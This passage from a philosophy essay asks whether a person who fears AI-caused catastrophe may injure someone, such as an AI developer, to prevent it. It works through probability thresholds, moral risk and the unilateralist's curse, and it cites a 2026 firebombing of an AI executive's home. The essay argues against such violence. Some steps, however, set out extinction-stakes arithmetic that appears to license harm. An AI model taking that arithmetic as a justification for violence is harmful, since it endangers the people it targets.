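Mara can reply that these rules can do only limited harm. An acquitted criminal may offend again, and patients may wait longer for a cure, but civilisation survives. If she is right about AI, a rule that restrains her might allow civilisation to be destroyed. Anyone who believes in a gap between rational belief and permission to harm has to admit that this could happen. In some possible cases, someone reads the evidence correctly and the injury would save everyone, but she is still not permitted to inflict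 it given what she can know. The act is then fact-relatively permissible but evidence-relatively impermissible.

That is a serious drawback, but it would arise only if the injury would avert the catastrophe and nothing less harmful would prevent it. We could not avoid it by making an exception for sufficiently terrible predictions, because people who are wrong about a catastrophe believe in it just as firmly as people who are right. An inquisitor who thought that heresy led to eternal damnation could claim higher stakes than Mara's.

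A rational belief can sometimes be enough to permit harm, even when others dispute it. Suppose a woman sees a man dragging a struggling child towards a cliff edge, and another bystander with an equally good view insists that it's a game. She may surely knock the man down if there is no other way to stop him, even though someone competent disagrees. A rule allowing people to act in such cases works well because they are right often enough and have little time to make sure. We have no comparable reason to trust people who would injure someone because of a disputed forecast of an event that has never happened.

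## Setting the probability required and computing the moral risk

The woman at the cliff edge might be mistaken about the man she knocks down, as might anyone who uses force to protect others. If such people need more than a rational belief but less than certainty, we have to decide how probable it must be that the harm is justified. *In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) considers two ways for deontologists to do this. Deontologists think an act can be wrong even if it has the best outcome, as when someone kills one person and uses the organs to save five. They could set a fixed threshold, like the criminal law's "beyond a reasonable doubt", or they could use decision theory, which weighs everything at stake by its probability, and give extra weight to harming the innocent. Lazar rejects the threshold and favours decision theory.

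### Problems with a fixed threshold

Suppose Mara may injure someone only if there is at least a 0.9 chance that the injury is justified. She doesn't meet this threshold, because her justification depends on a catastrophe to which she gives only a 0.6 chance. But it is hard to say why the threshold should be 0.9 rather than 0.85, or why there should be a sharp line at all. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney gives the example of an outing that might break a promise to a friend. It would be odd if there were nothing wrong with going when the chance of breaking the promise was 0.27, but going were strictly wrong when it was 0.28.

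Thresholds also cause trouble when risks add up. If the highest acceptable risk of wronging someone is 0.1, a person may do either of two acts that each carry an independent risk of 0.08. But she may not do both, because the chance that at least one of them wrongs somebody is about 0.15.

Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, objects to rules that let people ignore improbable possibilities. Suppose a firefighter deciding whether to start a controlled burn may disregard any possibility with a probability below 0.01. The chance that the weather will turn dangerous is higher than that, but the firefighter can divide it into smaller possibilities, such as a slightly stronger wind from the west or a slightly higher temperature, until each falls below 0.01, and so ignore them all. A jury avoids this problem if it adds up all its doubts before comparing the total with the threshold.

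Lazar's other objection is that a threshold measures the wrong thing. Underwood (2019), in *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, explains it with a case of Derek Parfit's. Floodwater threatens a hundred miners, who are all in one of two shafts, and we don't know which. Closing the first gate saves all of them if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves ninety wherever they are. We should obviously close the third gate, even though we know that one of the others would save everyone and so would be the best choice in light of all the facts. If we looked for the act most likely to be right in that sense, we would close one of the first two gates and risk all hundred lives. Lazar concludes that we should weigh the reasons themselves by their probability, rather than "fetishize the objective verdicts".

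Tarsney nevertheless thinks one threshold, a probability of 0.5, can be defended. Suppose a man has tickets for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon, and that keeping a promise matters more than any amount of pleasure. Painting then turns out at least as well as enjoying the game without breaking a promise only if he did promise, while going to the game turns out that well only if he did not. If the chance that he promised is at least 0.5, painting is at least as likely as going to the game to turn out that well, and only painting avoids any risk of breaking a promise. Below 0.5, neither option does better on both counts, so he may go to the game.

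This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but 0.5 seems far too lenient for serious injuries. It would let someone inflict them despite a 0.49 chance that the victim was innocent.

### Weighing a wrongful injury by its probability

In decision theory, we list the ways the world might be, judge how strong the reasons for or against an act would be in each, multiply each strength by the probability that the world is that way, and add up the results. Lazar argues that this is compatible with deontology, because the reasons can include duties as well as good outcomes, and duties not to harm can weigh more than duties to help. Lazar allows people to reject the act with the highest total if it would require a very large sacrifice from them. But this permission concerns burdens on themselves, and Mara would be imposing a burden on somebody else.

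We can derive a simple rule in this spirit. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is both justified and effective, *B* the harm it would then avert, *V* the cost of harming an innocent person, and *k* the extra weight we give to doing harm compared with failing to prevent it. With probability *p* the act achieves *B*, and with probability 1 − *p* it costs *kV*. The expected good exceeds the expected wrong only if

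*pB* > (1 − *p*)*kV*.

Adding *pkV* to both sides and dividing by *B* + *kV* gives

*p* > *kV* / (*B* + *kV*).

If *k* is 9 and the harm averted equals the harm done, the required probability is 9/10, or 0.9. If the harm averted is ten times as great, it falls to 9/19, or about 0.47. The table shows how much the required probability changes with *k*.

| Extra weight on doing harm (*k*) | *B* = *V* | *B* = 10*V* | *B* = 1,000*V* |
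|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.009 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The rule treats every failure as the injury of an innocent person, even when the target is responsible for a threat and the injury fails to avert it. This is not a large simplification, because on McMahan's account nobody is liable to a harm that averts nothing.

Unlike a fixed threshold, the rule requires less certainty when more is at stake, which seems right when we compare saving a finger with saving a city. Tarsney objects that an approach of this kind gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. Once a wrongful injury has a finite moral weight, a large enough benefit can always outweigh it.

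How serious a mistake is may also depend on how likely it was. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar claims that riskier killings are graver wrongs, and he extends this to cases where the killer doubts whether the victim is liable. Allie hears that a sniper is firing on a crowd and sees a man who seems to be aiming a rifle. In one version, radio reports and a telescope make her 99 per cent sure that he is the sniper. In the other, she sees him only dimly and puts the chance at 20 per cent. In both versions she kills him, and he turns out to have been holding a camera. Lazar thinks she wrongs him more in the second.

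As an illustration, Lazar sets the badness of killing an innocent person at 50 if the killer was certain the victim was liable and 100 if she was certain the victim was innocent, with a steady rise in between. If the probability of liability is 0.5, the badness of a mistake is 75 and the expected badness is 37.5. If the probability is 0.1, these figures are 95 and 85.5. Applying the same proportions to the rule with *k* at 9 lowers the required probability from 0.9 to about 0.84 when *B* equals *V*, and from 0.47 to about 0.42 when *B* is ten times *V*. The adjustment therefore favours people with strong evidence and makes almost no difference for someone who is very likely to be wrong.

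### Soldiers who doubt their cause

The extra weight *k* represents the common conviction that harming people is worse than failing to protect them. The same conviction underlies McMahan's presumption that a soldier who doubts his government's case for war should refuse to fight. McMahan calls this the argument from moral risk in *Collectivist Defenses of the Moral Equality of Combatants*. The moral risk of an act is the chance that it is seriously wrong, weighted by how wrong it would be.

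The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria thought that caution favoured obedience. He argued that if subjects refused to fight whenever they had doubts, they might deliver their country to its enemies, which would be much worse than fighting in a doubtful war. McMahan replies that a single soldier's refusal will rarely affect the outcome. He also thinks that a soldier's own reason not to kill innocent people is almost as strong even if another soldier would do the same killing in his place.

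The soldier has another reason to refuse, which comes from the history of war. McMahan thinks it obvious that wars in which both sides were unjust outnumber wars in which both were just. Suppose that of ten wars, three were unjust on both sides and seven on one side only. Then thirteen of the twenty sides fought unjustly. So even if the arguments about a particular war seem evenly balanced, a soldier should suspect that his own side is in the wrong. Most soldiers in unjust wars have believed that their cause was just, often because their governments deceived them, and he has no obvious reason to think himself an exception.

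McMahan still permits a soldier to fight if the soldier has justified high confidence that the war is just. Larry May goes further, arguing in *Contingent Pacifism and the Moral Risks of Participating in War* that the moral risks make pacifism a reasonable option. In the book *Contingent Pacifism*, May writes that soldiers should refuse to fight because the risk of killing people who have a right not to be killed is so great. McMahan explains in *Pacifism and Moral Theory* that the view is "contingent" because it allows that killing innocent people in war could in principle be justified, but holds that wars in practice kill too many of them. A reviewer of May's book asks what a country under attack should do if economic pressure on the aggressor fails.

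That is a serious objection to telling whole armies not to fight, but it has less force in Mara's case, where only one person would hold back. Unlike Mara, the soldier also has orders from an authority he has some reason to obey. If he should refuse when he is unsure, she has even more reason to refuse. Her credence of 0.6 in one part of her justification is not the high confidence McMahan has in mind.

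### Whose probability counts

The rule requires a probability, but Mara and her peers would give different ones. Lazar measures the risk of a killing by the agent's own credence, if it is sincere and sane. This seems to favour the steadfast believer.

Lazar gives two arguments about Allie's decision to demolish a building with a man trapped inside. The first is about respect. If she goes ahead believing there is a 0.8 chance of killing someone, she shows that she values an innocent life at no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. If she thinks the chance is 0.01, she might value it at up to a hundred times the profit. We can infer this only from a probability she had in mind. The second argument is about security, which Lazar understands as not having to depend on luck to avoid being wronged. By acting at 0.8, Allie shows that she would also go ahead whenever she thought the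 risk was lower, so people's lives depend more on luck than if she had acted when she thought the risk was only 0.01. Here too, we infer what else she would be prepared to do from her own credence.

The sincerity requirement excludes someone who tells herself that the risk is small when she knows better, and the sanity requirement excludes a belief that fire cannot hurt people. But a foolish belief can meet both requirements. Suppose Allie hears a human cry from a building in central London and sincerely takes it for the call of a bushbaby, a small African primate. Lazar thinks this is very stupid but not insane, so her low credence still determines how gravely she wrongs the man inside.

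Even if Lazar is right about that, it does not follow that she was permitted to demolish the building. Lazar's thesis is about how grave a wrong is, and he allows that she may act wrongly by failing to know what her evidence shows. If her credence alone settled what she may do, people could gain permission to harm others by being careless. A worker who didn't bother to listen at the door would be freer to demolish the building than one who listened and heard a voice.

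An evidential standard avoids this result by asking what the available evidence supports. According to Underwood, Lazar uses a similar standard for whether defensive harm is necessary, asking what a reasonable agent would think given the defender's evidence. Underwood shows the appeal of such a standard in discussing an example from McMahan. The police have warned a householder that a murderer who kills whole families has escaped nearby. That night the murderer's identical twin, who knows nothing of the escape, comes to the door to ask for a telephone, and the householder takes aim at him to protect his family. Underwood finds it intolerable to say that the householder forfeits his own right to life through such a reasonable mistake. Anyone in his place would have believed the same thing, so the example supports acting on good evidence rather than on any belief one happens to hold.

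Mara's evidence includes her peers' dissent, so under an evidential standard that dissent would usually still affect the probability. The right-reasons view is an exception. On that view, if she has read the research correctly and the dissent doesn't change the research's support for 0.6, the evidential probability is still 0.6.

A standard based on reliability would make dissent relevant again even then. Suppose Allie's listening device reports a 0.99 chance that a building is empty, while two equally good devices detect a voice. In past cases where one device disagreed with the other two like this, it was right only a third of the time. Allie should use one third as the probability, even if her device happens to be working perfectly today. Similarly, we could ask how often forecasts like Mara's have proved correct when equally good judges rejected them.

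As before, it is hard to decide which past forecasts are similar enough to Mara's to count. A reliability standard also gives her no credit for having reasoned well. Still, the person at risk has a strong claim to it, because their safety should not depend on the private confidence of someone who is considering harming them. Lazar's standard seems better for judging how much disrespect Mara shows, and a reliability standard for judging whether she may go ahead.

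### Mara's figures

The choice of standard matters less than it seems, because *p* is much smaller than Mara's credence in the catastrophe. It is smaller because the injury is justified and effective only if four of the five claims distinguished earlier are all true. The rule accounts for the fifth, proportionality, through *B*, *V* and *k*.

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any survey. Each probability assumes that the claims above it are true, so we can multiply them.

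| Claim | Mara's credence | Pooled with one peer | Certain of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat is real | 0.6 | 0.15 | 1 |
| The target is liable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The act is effective | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Nothing milder is available | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All four | 0.003 | 0.00075 | 0.005 |

At Mara's credence of 0.6, the chance that the injury is justified and effective is 3 in 1,000. If she pools her credence with one peer's by taking the geometric mean of their odds, the chance falls to less than 1 in 1,000. The first figure is four times the second, but both are far below the required probabilities of 0.9, 0.47 and Tarsney's 0.5. Even if she were certain that a catastrophe was coming, the chance would be only 5 in 1,000.

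So being steadfast about the threat gains Mara very little. Raising its probability from 0.6 to 1 would multiply the product by less than two, whereas raising the chance that the act is effective from 0.05 to 1 would multiply it by twenty. Her case depends most on claims like the act's effectiveness, which she has studied less than the threat.

Mara could fairly object that almost anything looks improbable once we divide it into enough steps, especially if we forget to adjust each probability for the steps before it. But she falls short even on much more generous figures. If we give liability 0.8, effectiveness 0.2 and the lack of a milder option 0.5, the product is still only 0.048, about a tenth of what the rule requires when the harm averted is ten times the harm done.

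She could also drop the claim of liability and present the injury as the lesser evil. That removes one factor and doubles her original product to 0.006, but she must then accept that she would be injuring someone who still has a right not to be injured.

### When extinction is at stake

Mara's best reply is that ten times the harm is absurdly low, since she is trying to save everyone. With *k* at 9, the rule permits the injury once the harm averted is about 3,000 times the harm done if *p* is 0.003, or about 12,000 times if *p* is 0.00075. If extinction is at least as bad as eight billion such injuries, the required probability is only about one in a billion. Mara's estimate is millions of times higher. Even her peers' 0.02 would give a product of 0.0001, still far above the required probability, so on this reasoning dissent about the threat would make no difference.

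But the rule has assumed that if the act fails, the only cost is the injury. An act that can lower the risk of extinction may also be able to raise it, and the LessWrong essay on violence argues that violence would do so. Let *d* be the amount by which we expect the act to lower the probability of catastrophe, *u* the amount by which we expect it to raise it, and *S* how bad the catastrophe would be. The expected benefit is

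(*d* − *u*)*S*.

Since *S* is positive, the sign of this product depends only on whether *d* is greater than *u*. If it is not, a larger *S* makes the act worse.

With Mara's figures, multiplying 0.6, 0.05 and 0.2 gives an expected reduction in risk of 0.006 compared with the best milder option. We leave out liability because it does not affect how far the risk falls. Suppose there is also a one in ten chance that the act backfires and raises the risk by ten percentage points. The expected increase is 0.01, so on balance the act raises the risk by 0.004. That amounts to 3.2 million additional expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, or 32 million if it would kill eight billion.

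By Mara's own estimate, there is a 0.4 chance that no catastrophe will come, and her act could reduce that chance. She therefore can't say that there is nothing left to lose, as someone certain of extinction could.

Dissent about how the act would change the risk has a different effect from dissent about the threat. However many sceptics of the threat Mara includes in an average of probabilities, the result stays above zero, so large enough stakes will still outweigh the injury. But averaging expected changes in risk can turn a reduction into an increase. If Mara expects the act to lower the risk by 0.006 and one peer expects a rise of 0.004, their average is still a reduction of 0.001. With a second such peer, the average becomes an increase of about 0.0007, and a larger catastrophe then strengthens the case against the injury.

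Even if Mara has read the evidence about AI correctly, that does not help her with this question, on which even people who fear AI more than she does disagree with her. If she says that nobody can predict how the world would respond to violence, she loses her positive reason to act, but the injury to the target is still just as predictable.

She may still stand by her estimate that the act would lower the risk overall. If she is entitled to that estimate, the argument about whether the act would raise or lower the risk does not rule out the act.

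### Replies from rights and from fanaticism

The target's right not to be injured might block the act even if its expected effect is good. To represent this in the rule, we would give *k* a very high or even infinite value. Tarsney describes a model in which violating an absolute prohibition counts as infinitely bad. But as *k* grows without limit, the required probability approaches 1, and nobody could take even a slight risk of harming an innocent person. Allie, for example, could not demolish any building, however carefully she had checked it.

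Defenders of strict constraints have tried to avoid this. Tarsney's threshold of 0.5 would stop Mara however bad the catastrophe, provided that refraining is certainly permissible. Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) that absolutists can handle risk with ordinary expected utility theory. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach defends moral constraints against the charge that they give no satisfactory verdict when we might be violating them. These proposals remain controversial, and a critic can say that they protect one person however much everyone else stands to lose.

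Most deontologists accept a more moderate view. Lazar writes that they typically allow intentionally violating someone's right to life only to avoid a rare and severe catastrophe, if at all. Mara would say that this is her situation. But an exception for averting a catastrophe does not obviously cover an act with a 0.006 chance of averting one. Deontologists also tend to be sceptical about seriously harming a few people to give many people smaller benefits. The target would certainly suffer a serious injury, while everybody else would gain at most a slightly better chance of survival. Mara can answer that if the act worked, each of them would gain a whole life, and that the benefit looks small only before the outcome is known. Philosophers disagree about whether to compare people's prospects or what actually happens to them, so this objection weakens her case without defeating it.

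The other reply is that reasoning like Mara's leads to fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweighs everything else. If the required probability were one in a billion, a man who believed that injuring his neighbour had a one in a hundred million chance of saving humanity would be permitted to do it. Hardly anyone would accept that. Such reasoning also gives people an incentive to imagine ever larger disasters, since doubling the size of a disaster makes up for halving its probability.

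One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this "discounting" and notes that it would solve many persistent problems, including the difficulty absolutists have with slight risks of violating a duty. Lazar's point about the firefighter applies here, because whether a possibility is improbable enough to ignore may depend on how finely we divide it. Some decision theorists accept the fanatical conclusion instead, because they think every way of avoiding it has worse consequences.

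Discounting negligible probabilities would rule out the man with the neighbour but probably not Mara, since 0.003 is not negligible. If we could ignore chances of that size, Allie could ignore a 3 in 1,000 chance that somebody was in the building, even if she could easily check.

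## Allowing for everyone else who could act on the same belief

Other people share Mara's fear of AI, and any of them could decide to hurt somebody because of it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that people in this position should be more cautious than if nobody else could act. When any one of many people can bring something about, it tends to happen too often, because whoever most overestimates its value acts first. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

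One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have carried out in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The rabbits would have arrived even if everyone else in the country had thought importing them a bad idea.

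### How small errors add up

Suppose that 20 well-meaning people each consider an act that would do more harm than good. Each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the act good, and anyone who judges it good goes ahead. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one person acts is about 64 per cent. With 100 people, it is over 99 per cent.

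In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each person estimates the value of the act. The estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value is negative, a person acts wrongly whenever the error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero. If *e* is the chance of such an error and *N* is the number of people, the chance that somebody acts is

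1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ.

If the true value is −1 and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, *e* is about 0.16, and with four people the chance is about 50 per cent.

Nobody in this model is selfish or leans towards acting. The average of everyone's estimates may be very accurate, and it tends to become more accurate as the group grows. But the highest estimate determines what happens, and adding people tends to push it further above the truth.

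The curse is worse for acts like Mara's than for many of the standard examples. Once somebody has published a secret, a second person who publishes it adds little harm. But every injury has a new victim, so the expected number of mistaken injuries also matters. This is *N* times *e*, or one injury with 20 people and five with 100. Unlike the chance that somebody acts, this number does not depend on whether people form their opinions independently. If all 20 people copied their opinion from one person, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that anyone acted, but all 20 would then act, so the expected number of injuries would still be one.

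*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay for people who campaign on behalf of AI systems that might have minds, says that acting alone is harmless when mistakes are small and easy to reverse, or when the person who acts bears the burdens and everyone else benefits. Neither condition holds when someone seriously injures another person. The essay also points out that the most error-prone people will act alone most often and probably do it worst.

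A belief held by very many people can therefore lead to violence even if hardly any of them are inclined to it. If a million people shared a belief, and each had a one in a million chance of wrongly concluding that it called for violence, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them would reach that conclusion.

On 10 April 2026 someone firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old man from Texas, who they say had written about his opposition to AI companies. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), he has pleaded not guilty and faces federal and local charges, including attempted murder. On 8 July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, and the court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. In June,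 Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were also looking into whether he had help.

If his lawyer is right, the case fits the model poorly, because the model is about people who weigh the evidence sensibly and make ordinary mistakes. It still illustrates how small a fraction of believers is enough for an attack to occur, since a great many people believe that AI endangers humanity and almost none of them have attacked anyone.

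### Being the only one ready to act

If Mara finds that she alone is ready to act, this is evidence that she has made a mistake. Suppose she starts out thinking that the act is as likely to do good as harm. She and her peers each have a 50 per cent chance of recognising a good act and a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful act for a good one. When Mara judges the act good, the odds that it is good rise to ten to one, so she is about 91 per cent confident.

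She then learns that four peers have considered the same act and held back. All four would do so about 6 per cent of the time if the act were good and about 81 per cent of the time if it were harmful, so her confidence that it is good should fall to 43 per cent. If nineteen peers have held back, the chance that she is right is about one in 20,000. Her peers' restraint is higher-order evidence because it bears on her judgement rather than on the act itself.

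Mara can object that people may have other reasons for not hurting anyone, such as fear of prison or never having thought of doing so. If only one in ten of those who judged the act good would carry it out, the inaction of nineteen peers would lower her confidence only to 81 per cent, but the inaction of a hundred would lower it to 9 per cent. Many of those who fear AI most have also publicly rejected violence, so she doesn't have to guess what they think.

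Finding someone who agrees with her would not reassure her much either, because in a large enough movement almost any bad idea will have a second supporter. The essay on digital minds extends the curse to acts that need two people. In the simple case with a 5 per cent error rate, the chance that at least two people wrongly favour the act is 26 per cent in a group of 20 and 96 per cent in a group of 100.

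### Changing one's mind or only one's conduct

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who are acting for the common good when any one of them could act alone. Under it, each person should become less likely to act, by just enough that the act would no longer happen too often if everyone did the same. There are several ways to comply, and they differ in what they require of someone who wants to keep her beliefs.

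People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which can work by changing their beliefs. It often fails, because the people concerned may not know of one another and some disagreements survive any amount of discussion. Mara has already talked to her peers, and it changed nothing.

They can also correct their own estimates, as sensible bidders do at auctions. The bidder who values an item most highly wins it, and has probably overestimated its worth, which is known as the winner's curse. A careful bidder therefore asks what the item is likely to be worth if hers turns out to be the highest bid, and offers less. Someone in Mara's position should likewise ask how good the act is likely to be if she is the only one who favours it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier draft, write this as

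P(*V* | win) = P(win | *V*) × P(*V*) / P(win),

where *V* is the true value of the act and "win" means being the person whose decision settles the matter. The formula gives more weight to those values of the act that would make everyone else hold back, and these are mostly low.

They work out how much caution this requires when good and harmful acts are equally common and people's errors are about as large as the differences between acts. A person who alone can act should do so whenever her estimate of the act's value is above zero. With two people, the estimate should be above 0.54, and with four, above 1. At an estimate of 1, she would already be about 76 per cent confident that the act was good before allowing for the others.

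This method requires Mara to correct her estimate of what the injury would achieve, but she can keep her credence of 0.6 in a catastrophe, which is the belief she has been defending. So even a philosopher who thinks she may be steadfast about AI could expect her to make this correction. If she is also steadfast about the value of the injury, she will refuse.

The remaining way is to defer to the group about what to do but not about what to believe. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most enthusiastic person would work. If only the tallest person could decide, the group would have no tendency to act too often, though it would still be subject to that person's mistakes. More practically, people can obey existing laws and customs that prevent the problem, hold a majority vote and respect the result, or,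 where no vote is possible, act only if they think a majority would approve.

A steadfast believer can follow any of these rules. She can still think the injury would be for the best but not carry it out, because she isn't the person who should decide. This reason for restraint is more specific than the general argument about rules for fallible people, because it depends on how many others could do the same thing. If she were the only person who could act, it would no longer apply, but the target's rights and the doubts about whether the injury would work would remain.

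Whether deference removes Mara's permission to act or is only good advice depends on one's moral theory. A rule consequentialist, who thinks acts are wrong if they break the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, may say that acting alone is wrong even in the rare case where it would help. Others treat such rules as guides to what is right on other grounds. On that view, the rule would give no reason for restraint to someone who knew that her case was an exception, but Mara has no way of knowing whether hers is one.

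It can be hard to decide who should have a vote, real or imagined. Counting only people able to act may skew the result, because those who thought the act a bad idea may never have acquired the means. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone competent to judge, or everyone the act would affect. The choice of voters could change the outcome for some acts, but it is hard to see how it would in Mara's case. Nearly everyone is physically able to injure someone, and there is no sign of a majority for doing so among the public, AI researchers or people who expect a catastrophe. The target, whom the injury would affect most, would presumably vote against it.

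This argument does not give every dissenter a veto. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse, when one person can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. In Norse myth, the god Baldr could return from the dead if everything in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused. If one peer's objection always settled the matter, whoever erred most against acting would make the decision. A majority vote prevents any one person from either forcing or blocking the action, so the weight of opinion against Mara matters, rather than the mere existence of disagreement.

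### How people decide in experiments

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people allow for the curse, using eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847 more. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. In each case, the people who could bring about an event shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

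They found that people often brought about an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative based on their own information, even though others might know more. People also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from doing something that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. The second helped most when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. Mara knows that the stakes are high, but a very large number of people could do what she is considering.

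Baldava describes one of the games in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of it. A group had to open one of two boxes, only one of which contained a reward. The group opened box A unless at least one member insisted on box B. Each member had a private hint pointing to one of the boxes, with a stated chance of being right between 51 and 100 per cent, and had to decide how strong a hint would justify insisting on B.

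Someone playing alone should follow even a hint that is only 51 per cent reliable. In a group, a player's choice matters only if nobody else has insisted on B, which suggests that the others' hints were weak or pointed to A. If hints of every strength are equally common and all the players reason this way, each should insist on B only when their hint is at least 67 per cent reliable in a group of two, 74 per cent in a group of three and 93 per cent in a group of twenty.

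In Baldava's simulation, an average threshold of about 76 per cent approximates the participants' behaviour in groups of three when the reward is one cent. The threshold for groups of twenty is less than half a percentage point higher. If that is roughly right, people were cautious enough in very small groups but hardly more cautious in large ones. When the reward is in box A, a group of twenty who all use a threshold of 76 per cent will wrongly open box B about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent if they all use a threshold of 93 per cent.

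The size of the reward does not change the best threshold, because a bigger reward makes both kinds of mistake worse. The same holds for Mara if her act could raise the risk of catastrophe as well as lower it. The experiments did not involve violence, and most people would be much more reluctant to injure someone than to open a box. Still, the experiments suggest that professional training and good intentions are not enough to make people allow for the curse.

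### Whether careful people need a rule

Some critics think the curse affects only people who reason badly. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, applies Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result about juries. A rational person who cares only about the outcome will take into account that her decision matters only if nobody else acts. So it can't be rational for everyone to follow their own impression. It also can't be rational for everyone to hold back whatever their impression, because then nobody's inaction would reveal anything, and each person could again trust her own judgement. The solution is for people with a favourable impression to act only some of the time, as if at random.

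An example shows how much this helps. Suppose 15 people each have an impression that is 75 per cent accurate, the act is as likely to be good as harmful, and wrongly acting is as bad as wrongly holding back. Each person with a favourable impression should then act with a probability of about 0.15. The table compares this rule with following one's own impression and with a majority vote.

| How the group decides | A harmful act happens | A good act fails to happen |
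|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their own impression | 99% | almost never |
| Everyone corrects for the others | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Rational correction more than halves the number of harmful acts, but they still happen 43 per cent of the time. The essay accepts that a vote is far better. So the objection shows that the curse is weaker among ideally rational people, but not that they should rely on their private judgement when they could ask one another.

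It is also doubtful that real people correct themselves this well. The essay cites a study of federal auctions in which firms behaved very rationally, but firms can learn from one auction to the next. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports results from a laboratory experiment by Holt and Sherman in which people offered 3.78 on average for an item when fully rational buyers would have offered about 3. When there was no winner's curse to allow for, they offered 2.03, almost exactly the rational 2. Evidently they could make a sensible offer, but went wrong when they had to consider what it would mean for the offer to succeed. Mara has had no practice with the decision she faces, and she could not learn from a mistake in time to spare the person she had injured.

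Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that individuals always need to worry about it, because institutions often deal with the problem for them. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later testing exists to catch the dangers. Society even benefits when entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong thinks extra caution matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and future AI falls under all three.

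Mara has to justify an injury, and institutions have dealt with injuries for a very long time. That is true even if they cannot help with AI, as she might conclude. The law against assault takes the decision away from the person most convinced that an assault is necessary. Others can catch the chemist's mistakes because they check the drug before anyone takes it, but if Mara ignores the law, nobody will check her reasoning before the target is hurt.

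### The record of lone dissenters

Bostrom and colleagues are most troubled by a historical objection to their principle. They admit it is not clear that following the principle in past cases would have made things better, since much of what we now regard as progress began with people whose contemporaries opposed them. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

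*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the point more forcefully. It adds Galileo, who defended the view that the Earth goes round the Sun, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It also names Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, who rescued people from the Nazis and from slavery. The essay argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, whether from loyalty to their friends or from the threat of prison, and that a general principle of conformity would only add to it.

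Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. In that case, the principle would be most useful where such deference is now weak. These replies are reasonable, but the principle might still have stopped some very valuable acts.

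The examples help Mara much less than they first seem to. Galileo and Semmelweis argued for a view, Ellsberg disclosed documents, Petrov declined to report an alarm as genuine, and Schindler and Tubman helped people escape. None of them is on the list for seriously injuring someone to prevent a disaster that other competent people did not expect. It is striking that an essay defending lone dissenters includes no such case, although six examples chosen to make a point cannot show how often lone dissenters are right.

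Speech and disclosure can also do great harm, and a published weapon design may be more dangerous than any single assault. But speech usually needs other people's cooperation to have much effect, while an injury takes effect whether or not anyone else agrees that it was needed. One commenter on the essay observes that nothing spreads without an audience's consent, so a badly mistaken writer can fail to persuade anybody. Galileo's readers, for example, could examine his arguments and reject them.

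Many people think the Germans who tried to kill Hitler were justified, although most of their compatriots would have condemned them. Their example counts against a rule that forbids all unauthorised violence, but it gives little support to someone who expects a future catastrophe and can still argue for laws to prevent it. The plotters did not have to rely on a disputed forecast, since Hitler was already waging war and committing mass murder, and no court or election could have removed him.

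## Applying the same limit to AI developers and to lawful action

A limit that stopped Mara from acting on a contested forecast but let everyone else do so would be hard to defend. AI developers act on contested forecasts too. Suppose Mara is thinking of injuring Theo, who leads a team training AI systems more capable than any now in use. Theo agrees with Mara's peers that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.02. If he is wrong, other people will suffer the consequences, and hardly any of them have agreed to take the risk.

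### The case against the developer

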